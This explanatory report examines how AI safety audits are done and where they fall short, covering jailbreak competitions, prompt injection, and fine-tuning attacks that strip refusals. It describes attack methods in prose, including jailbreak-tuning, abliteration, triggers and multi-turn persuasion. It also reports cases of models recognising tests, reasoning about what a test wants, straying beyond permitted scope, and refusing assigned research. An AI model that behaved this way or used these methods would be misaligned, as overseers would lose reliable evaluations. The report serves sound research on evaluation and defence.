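Developers also helped to design the scenarios, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. Hiding the models' names limits bias among the participants, but it can't correct for scenarios that resemble one company's training data. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a similar overlap may explain why attacks on coding agents had the lowest success rate of the three types of agent, at 2.5%. Those scenarios used real coding transcripts, which may resemble the data developers use for safety training.

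The competition has since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in early 2026, April, June, July and August.

### A running record of results

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open models doing worst. The tracker is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

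Two of the benchmarks test safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Each has scores for 54 models, and a score is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. Three of the newest reports, all from November 2026, give these results:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

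On these figures, a jailbreak attempt involving chemical weapons is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra, and one involving biological weapons is about twice as likely. The figures measure single attempts, so they are a poor guide to how likely someone is to succeed if they spend a week trying.

The tracker also covers Gray Swan's competitions. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates per attempt for the two competitions described above and the one held in November 2026.

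| Competition | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | 22 | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning) | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 13 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

The lowest rate fell each time, but the tasks, participants and rules for success differed, so the columns don't show a trend. The rows are more useful because participants in each competition attacked all the models under roughly the same conditions. In every competition, attacks succeeded several times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, and in November 2026 they succeeded 38 times as often.

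Whitehead calls the tracker independent. Gray Swan writes the tests and publishes the results itself, but it also helps developers secure their models and sells security services to other companies.

### When two developers tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at ranking conflicting instructions but did worse on its jailbreak tests than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic focused on how models behave in long simulated scenarios and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to cooperate with simulated users' harmful requests.

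A rival developer has some advantages as an auditor. It employs people whose job is to attack models, understands how such models are trained, and has no reason to flatter a competitor's product. But it is only partly independent. It gains if the other company's model looks worse than its own. When two developers audit each other, each knows that the other is about to publish results on its models, which may encourage both to be polite. They also share an interest in persuading governments that developers can check one another.

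The choice of tests also affects the results. OpenAI developed its jailbreak tests while working on its own models, so o3 may have been trained against similar attacks when Claude had not. In the spring 2025 competition, where neither company chose the attacks, participants succeeded less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet than against o3. This suggests that a company's own test is a poor basis for ranking its rivals, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because the competition used older Claude models and mostly different kinds of task.

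### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models might be better at recognising tricks because they would understand the situation better. Davies recalls that people expected this when he started in the field. It would be convenient if true, because developers are going to make models more capable anyway.

The evidence that more capable models are more robust is weak. UK AISI compared models' robustness in the spring 2025 competition with their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a linear relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.096. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 30% of the time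 even if capability made no difference.

Models with similar capability can differ in how well they resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA's hardest questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

A developer's larger models sometimes resist attacks better than its smaller ones. In the later competition, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. OpenAI's models didn't follow this pattern in spring 2025. Attacks worked slightly more often on o1, a reasoning model, than on the older GPT-4o, and slightly more often on o3-mini when it was set to reason for longer. When a larger model does better, it may be because the developer spent more on protecting it.

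Greater capability can also make a system easier to attack. UK AISI points out that a capable model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the weaker model filtering its inputs cannot. The developer would then need to improve the filter to keep the system as secure as before.

Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' effort and investment. That explanation fits the large differences between developers better than capability does, and it means a developer's position can change quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, against their sample of successful attacks, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement may be specific to known attacks, since nobody had tailored them to the newer model.

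### Training or filters?

If the progress came mainly from filters, it won't help where a model runs without them. None of these audits tested the same product with each protection switched on and off, so the evidence about what caused the progress is indirect. UK AISI credits the progress on biological misuse to several measures that developers introduced at around the same time, including new safety training at OpenAI and new classifiers at Anthropic. The best clue is the gap between five hours and ten minutes on a single model. General improvements in refusal training ought to help with many kinds of harmful request, whereas developers often build a filter for one subject. A gap that large therefore suggests that filters produced much of the progress, although a developer could also have concentrated its safety training on biology.

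Training probably matters more for hidden instructions, because filters built to detect talk of pathogens wouldn't flag an email that tells an agent to approve a payment. Dziemian and colleagues also think that a model's family and training explain its robustness better than its general capability does. They nevertheless recommend that developers stop relying on training alone and limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. A single template, nearly unchanged, had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that developers' methods of training models to follow instructions share a weakness.

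GLM-5.2's results on CAISI's servers give some idea of what training can do without a filter. The model resisted public jailbreaks moderately well, so releasing a model's weights does not inevitably lead to a result like DeepSeek's 94%. But GLM-5.2 was easier to hijack than the American models and answered more of the sensitive biology questions.

Strong protection in biology can also leave legitimate users without answers to harmless questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly gives released models the same 542 biology prompts, without trying to jailbreak them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady results from early October to early November 2026. The one large exception was an Anthropic model that had been answering only about 37% of the harmless prompts and rose to about 57% in early November. Students and researchers would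 have welcomed the change, but an audit of the model from October would have been out of date a month later.

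## Does safety training survive changes to the model's weights?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and an attacker who does so may no longer need a jailbreak. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them through a paid service. The customer uploads example requests and answers, the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without seeing its weights. In both cases, the altered model may behave differently from the one the developer tested, so auditors have to test it separately.

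A developer keeps some control over a paid fine-tuning service, because it can inspect the training data, filter the new model's answers and close the account. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that nobody can recall a published model. Removing a model's capacity to refuse is called "abliteration".

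Safety training usually leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, and the weight changes that make it refuse may be small. Further training adjusts the same weights, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reinforce refusals, so the model can stop refusing while keeping the knowledge.

### The 2023 finding

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), summarises 2023 experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests. The models then helped with topics that were not in the ten examples, such as bombs and malware, which suggests that fine-tuning had removed a general habit of refusing rather than teaching them anything new about those topics.

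The attack also worked with examples that had no explicitly harmful content, so a developer could not prevent it just by screening the data for harmful text. Even training on popular, completely harmless datasets weakened the refusals, though by less. A company that customised a model for a school app might therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing.

A later experiment helps explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on a set of harmless questions, once with the dataset's own answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The dataset's answers made the model much less safe than its own answers did. Most of the damage therefore came from content or a format that was new to the model, rather than from the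 process of fine-tuning.

### Four developers' models

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, FAR.AI, February 2025) reports fine-tuning tests on four newer models. One was a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, whose weights are public. The others were the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost all the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. After "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, all four had harmfulness scores above 80%. OpenAI and Anthropic screened the training data, but this did not stop the attack.

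A high score can be misleading if the attack has also damaged the model. One altered version of R1 scored over 93%, but it no longer reasoned before answering, and its answers were much worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore read the responses from the version they reported and confirmed that it usually gave detailed help.

They also said that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models. The results therefore show weak safety training and weak screening, but not what an attacker could get from a service with good filters. All four models are now old. By June 2025 OpenAI appeared to have added protections. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned its GPT-4o mini on harmless data, the model became safer. That is encouraging for ordinary customers, but it doesn't show how well the service would resist an attack.

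### Measuring the safety gap

If a model's refusals are easy to remove, an auditor also needs to know what the model could do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, provide software that removes the safety training from an open model and tests the model before and after. They combine two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

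Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises once the safety training is gone. The two models in this table are invented.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45% | 80% |
| Compliance as released | 9% | 5% |
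| Dangerous capability as released | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Compliance after removal | 95% | 95% |
| Dangerous capability after removal | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Safety gap | 0.39 | 0.72 |

A smaller and a larger model can look equally safe as released, but without safety training the larger one is much more dangerous because it has more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy increased with size, and so did the safety gap, which is the difference in danger between a model with its safety training and the same model without it. A developer could therefore release a new model that refuses harmful requests as well as the previous one but is more dangerous because it is more capable.

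The measure is crude. If each question had four options, a model with no relevant knowledge would get a quarter of them right by guessing, and choosing the right option doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the model is as likely to comply when it can answer correctly as when it can't. The toolkit has only two methods of removing safety training, and a better one might reveal a larger gap.

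### Near-identical runs, different scores

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on harmless datasets, five times per dataset, changing only the seed. They then tested each model on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

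If a developer fine-tunes one model with a new defence and one without, the defence may have had no effect even if the defended model complies nine percentage points less often. Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested the same model repeatedly, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. An auditor comparing defences therefore needs several fine-tuning runs for each defence and more than one test of each model.

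Averaging a judge's scores won't correct a mistake it makes every time. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions in the same way, so a request for help with a crime might get a single letter in reply. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these useless answers as unsafe, so models that had lost the ability to answer properly looked dangerous.

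The choice of judge may also affect the conclusion about longer training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard and found that safety usually got worse at first and then recovered, and that two models with about 8 billion parameters ended up roughly as safe as they began. Fraser and colleagues, whose judge counted compliance, found no such recovery. The two studies also used different models and data, so the judge may not be the only reason their results differ.

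Counting every response without a refusal as harmful can exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning, as it can with jailbreaks. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), another fine-tuning study, compares a refusal detector with Llama Guard on 91,090 responses to harmful requests and reports that the two disagreed on 9,653 (about 11%). In 92% of these disagreements, the response contained no recognisable refusal but Llama Guard rated it safe.

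### Can training resist tampering?

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove before they release a model. One approach is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and train the model to stay safe despite it. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, but they have mostly tested their own defences, using different attacks and judges.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open models, five of them with extra defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could look successful even if it wrecked the model. One version of Qwen3-8B, for example, became very compliant, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

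All 21 models ended up with a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models. In smaller tests of two larger models, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.88, so size alone gave little protection.

The defences did not help much. A published model protected by one of them, TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but before any tampering it got only about 18% on the knowledge test, versus about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves and found that none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack. Once the researchers had tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might help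 against accidental damage or a careless attacker, but a serious attacker would try stronger attacks.

A newer defence, Patcher, has more promising results, although so far they come from its own developers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how Patcher simulates longer attacks than earlier methods do and reuses each one several times to save computing power. In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Patcher reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark from 56% to 18%. With a second set of attack data, the rate fell from 70% to 37%, and with a third, only from 76% to 71%. The paper's headline figures, reductions of 53% to 68% compared with the next-best method, all come from the first set, which was the most favourable to Patcher.

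TAR's results show why an outsider should repeat these tests. On that first set of attack data, Patcher's developers found that attacks succeeded 91% of the time against TAR and 56% of the time against a model with no special defence. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR made one of their models slightly more robust and had no effect on two others. Their tests came out before Patcher and don't cover it.

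All these defences try to preserve refusals. Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals has less to recover. TamperBench can test models built this way, but Hossain and colleagues haven't yet reported results for them.

### Catching malicious fine-tuning

A developer that sells fine-tuning can check each customer's job before letting anyone use the new model. Checking the training examples one at a time isn't enough, since in some attacks every example looks innocent. Testing the finished model may not be enough either, because an attacker can train it to behave normally until a request is encoded or contains a secret trigger.

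*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests whether a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, can detect malicious fine-tuning. The model can read the training data, query the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests adapted to whatever it suspects. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits on eight malicious models and five harmless ones, all of which they had made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

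With all its tools, the auditing agent detected 56.2% of malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flagged 1% of harmless jobs. More than 1% of its flags could be wrong, depending on how many customers are malicious.

For example, suppose that a service receives 100,000 jobs and 1 in 1,000 is malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 56 | 44 | 100 |
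| Harmless jobs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,055 | 98,945 | 100,000 |

About 95% of the flags (999 out of 1,055) are false alarms. The agent correctly clears 99% of the harmless jobs, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the attacks. If 1 job in 20 were malicious, about three-quarters of the same agent's flags would be correct.

A developer that automatically rejected every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it caught. If it instead had a person review the flagged jobs, that person would check only about 1% of all jobs and could still find more than half of the attacks. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or 1 harmless job in 1,800.

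The experiment was far too small to measure a rate that low. The 56.2% comes from 160 of the audits, all on malicious models, and the 1% false-positive rate comes from 100 others on harmless models, which produced one false alarm. Even if those 100 audits had been independent, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 5%, and they were not independent, because they were 20 repeats on each of five models.

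The detection rate is also less stable than it looks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the agent caught only 4.2% of malicious jobs when it couldn't run code, compared with 56.2% when it could. But when Egler and colleagues allowed 5% false positives, the two versions caught 59.5% and 60.1%. The gap at 1% probably comes from a few harmless models with very high risk scores, rather than from the value of running code.

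Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. One harmless job taught a model Kashmiri, and the model then occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't especially useful. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult harmless cases like this, so the agent might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary jobs. The agent might also miss more attacks once attackers know how it works. Attackers could also just retry existing methods. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of escaping detection, at least one of three would get through about 82% of the time.

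### Which version should an audit score?

Murphy and colleagues want auditors to judge every fine-tunable model by its "evil twin", a version with the same abilities but no refusals. A risk assessment would assume that the model will help with anything it can do. Hossain and colleagues also warn that testing only the original model can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

One argument for scoring a model as released is that most users will probably never alter it, and they need to know how it behaves in that form. Another is that a score after tampering may not distinguish good safety training from bad. In TamperBench, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. If an audit published only those scores, a developer would get almost no credit for making its model refuse more reliably.

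Supporters of open weights can also question how much harm altered models do in practice. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act as they became more capable. That conclusion was about policy rather than how to score an audit, and models have become far more capable since.

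The score after tampering should count for more than the score before it in a decision about whether to publish weights. One person who removes the refusals can publish the altered copy for everyone else, and the developer can't then undo the release. If every open model loses its refusals under a serious attack, the models differ mainly in what they can do.

Whether a model is scored as released or after tampering can change how worrying it looks. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 showed dual-use capabilities (ones that could serve good or harmful ends) similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far fewer dangerous requests. The missing refusals matter to someone scoring the released model, but for someone scoring it after tampering, the more important finding is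 that a model with public weights was about as capable as two leading closed ones.

Safeguards played little part in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, so it was close to a test without refusals. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. These figures are a better measure of the danger of publishing the weights than a refusal rate would be.

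Even "the released model" can refer to several versions that a customer might use. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model through its developer's own service, with a filter and extended reasoning switched on, and then through another company's servers with neither. Because the filter and the reasoning changed together, comparing the two sets of results couldn't show which was responsible for any difference.

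Closed models with a fine-tuning service need their own test. Henderson and colleagues argue that these models are nearly as risky as open ones, and the results support that claim when safety training is considered alone. But an attacker who fine-tunes a closed model still has to use it on the developer's servers. The auditor should therefore run the attack with the developer's screening of fine-tuning jobs, filters and account monitoring switched on, and report separately how the fine-tuned model behaves without them.

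## What does it prove when auditors find nothing?

Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and every one fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't claim a lower figure at that confidence level.

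The same reasoning works for any number of attempts. If each one succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor makes n independent attempts and gets no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 attempts with no harmful answers. At that rate, a service that received a million such attempts would still give about 100 harmful answers.

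Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no confidence interval, and that some present it as the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. They recommend calling it an observed frequency instead.

Even the 3/n bound is too low if the judge misses some successes or the attempts aren't independent. The 300 attempts might be 30 rewordings of each of ten attacks. If the rewordings of an attack nearly always succeed or fail together, the auditor has tried closer to ten attacks than 300, and the exact formula with n = 10 gives a bound of 26%.

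### Real attackers don't choose at random

A pollster can generalise from 1,000 voters drawn at random from the electorate. An auditor has no list of all possible attacks to draw from, so the bound applies only to further attempts of the kind the auditor made. Real attackers adapt instead of repeating those attempts.

Attackers can also share what they find. If a universal jailbreak exists but each attempt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, an auditor's 300 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Once somebody finds the jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it, and the success rate could rise to 50% in a day without any change to the model.

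For this reason, counting attackers is often more useful than counting attempts. If all 12 testers in the invented chemical-weapon test had failed, the bound with n = 12 would be 22%, so as many as a fifth of similarly skilled people might still succeed in 40 hours. If the true share were only 2%, all 12 testers would fail 78% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 equally skilled attackers would succeed is 87%. If that person published the method, others could use it.

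Ordinary use can also differ greatly from the auditor's test. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, the failure rate was 2.2% for self-harm and 15.2% for sexual content, about seven times as high. Requests for sexual content were also far more common. By the formula, the model would fail on about 1 message in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

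An audit can also find nothing because nobody tested for the relevant failure. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 170 tested only for kinds of risk that their developers had defined in advance.

### Has the model already seen the questions?

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes published test questions. A model may refuse a test question because that question was in its training data, yet answer a new one on the same subject. This problem, called contamination, can happen unintentionally. Yu and colleagues name it as a threat to safety benchmarks but don't measure how much it has inflated scores.

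An auditor can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model refuses 99% of the public questions and 85% of the new ones, the public score probably overstates how often the model refuses questions of this kind. Keeping questions private helps only until someone discloses them. If an auditor sends a developer the prompts that worked so the developer can fix the problem, the auditor can't treat those prompts as unseen the following year.

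Contamination matters much less when a red team invents its attacks during the audit, because the model can't have memorised an attack that didn't exist when its training ended. The developer may have trained the model against similar attacks, but such training does improve its defences, at least against attacks of that type.

### Does the model recognise the test?

A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as a company with an implausible name or a file that seems to invite misuse. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, a clean result will overstate its safety. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

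The effect can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its rates didn't match those in real use.

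In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and confirmed no cases. They tried to make the test realistic by imitating the software a company would use for such an assistant, then checked whether the models could tell records of the test from records of real work. None could do so reliably. Yet two, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could distinguish tests from real use when prompted to. These two may have done better than chance but still made many mistakes, which would reconcile the two findings.

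The same two models often refused to do the research. A model cannot sabotage a task it declines, so these refusals should not count towards n.

Testers can make tests more realistic by basing them on actual use. OpenAI takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has a different model continue them from the same point. If the task involves software tools, another language model imitates the tools' replies. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal that the conversation is a test, and OpenAI warns that newer models may recognize a setting as artificial even if older models did not.

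Realism can also conflict with safety. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that, after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. Without that access, a model is less able to harm outsiders during a test, but the missing connection may be another clue that the situation isn't real.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is probably less of a problem for jailbreak audits than for tests of how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. A hired tester and a criminal can send the same messages, and a model that becomes suspicious of both is working as intended. The problem is greater with stock benchmark prompts, since many don't resemble anything a real user would write.

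### Failures that take a conversation

A model that refuses a harmful request in the first message may agree to it several messages later. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whole conversations instead of single prompts, based on the company's experience of testing its own models.

Business Standard describes a test in which one AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can take a different course each time. One inappropriate response at any point fails the entire conversation. Anthropic also counts some refusals as failures, such as declining to engage with a user in crisis. In Anthropic's example, the user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless on its own.

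A test is harder to pass if one inappropriate response fails the whole conversation. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten responses has an 18% chance of failing. This rule is sensible for misuse, because an attacker may need only one useful answer, but it makes the result hard to compare with a score from single prompts.

Researchers at Cisco, which makes networking and security products, measured both. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for five of the models:

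| Model | Single prompt | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but clearly less safe over several messages. Anyone who chose between them based on single-prompt scores might have picked the wrong one.

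It is less clear how much of the increase comes from the conversations themselves. An attacker with several messages has several chances. If each attempt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed 24% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's result. But extra chances can't explain why Nova Micro did better over several messages. The two tests probably used attacks of different difficulty, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure only the effect of gradual persuasion.

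STING, a testing method from the Swiss university EPFL, makes the comparison fairer by measuring how quickly an attack succeeds as well as whether it does. An automated attacker splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and adjusts them during the conversation. According to Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, the researchers tried it on 176 harmful tasks for AI agents. Some models completed about twice as many tasks as in existing single-prompt tests.

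These results are a strong reason to distrust a clean score on a single-prompt benchmark such as HarmBench, but a weaker reason to distrust expert red-teaming, where testers can continue a conversation for as long as it seems useful.

### What a failed attack is worth

How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how likely the auditors were to find a flaw if there was one. Say that, before the audit, we think there is a 50% chance that a product has a universal jailbreak. A strong team would find an existing jailbreak 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability that there is one falls to 17%:

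(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular jailbreak, and a weak team that would find it only 10% of the time reports nothing. The probability falls only to 47%, so we have learned almost nothing. A failed attack is more informative when the team is more capable. But if any team, however weak, finds a jailbreak that works and that other people can reproduce, the probability rises to 100%.

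The 80% is hard to establish, though an audit team's record provides some evidence. UK AISI's experts have broken every set of safeguards they have tested, so their failure to break a new set would be more informative than a newcomer's. The auditor could also slip a deliberately weakened version of the product into the test to see whether the team notices. Researchers have run similar experiments by planting hidden objectives in models, but Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, argues that these experiments don't strongly support claims that current assessments are reliable. Its argument concerns models with dangerous aims of their own, but jailbreak auditors also need to know how often they miss flaws.

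If auditors report how many hours they spent, a failed attack can be used to estimate the minimum cost of a jailbreak. If the 12 testers had found nothing in a combined 480 hours, and the chance of finding a jailbreak was the same in every hour, the 3/n bound would be 3 discoveries per 480 hours. With 95% confidence, people of similar skill would need at least 160 hours on average to find one, which would cost at least $24,000 at $150 an hour. At the same rate, jailbreaking a product that takes an expert six hours would cost $900.

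This estimate covers only the first discovery, not later copying. The chance of discovery per hour may also rise as testers learn how the product responds. Still, a higher cost of discovery should deter some attackers, and others will have their accounts banned while they search. A developer deciding whether to release a product would reasonably want to know whether discovery costs closer to $900 or $24,000.

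A successful attack can settle only claims that it contradicts. One universal jailbreak refutes the claim that no expert can break the product in 40 hours, but not the claim that most novices will fail or that the safeguards make misuse harder.

People who do this work are cautious about null results but don't dismiss them. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. He also said there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems aren't gaming their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. That evidence consists largely of people looking for such behaviour and not finding it.

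### How long a result lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their products.

Changing a single setting can change an audit's result. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that no public benchmark or model card the researchers reviewed showed this kind of variation. The system prompt can matter even more. In an Anthropic test covered by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models strayed or looked outside their permitted area in 21–32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or less when the system prompt stated the rules.

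Audit results for one product may not apply to another. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the developer API. It cautioned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases based on evaluations rest on many assumptions, which developers should state and justify. Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to audits. They want each finding to come with validity conditions, the circumstances in which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important one changes. For the invented chemical-weapon test, the conditions might be these:

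| Condition | What would end it | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The developer retrains or replaces it | A notice from the developer, or different answers to a fixed set of prompts |
| The same filters | A looser threshold or a new classifier | Automated tests of what the filters block |
| The same system prompt and reasoning setting | An edited prompt or a new default | The developer's record of changes |
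| No public universal jailbreak | Someone posts one that works | Monitoring of forums, then a test of the jailbreak |
| Attack tools no better than at the time of the test | A much stronger automated attacker | A new audit on a fixed date |

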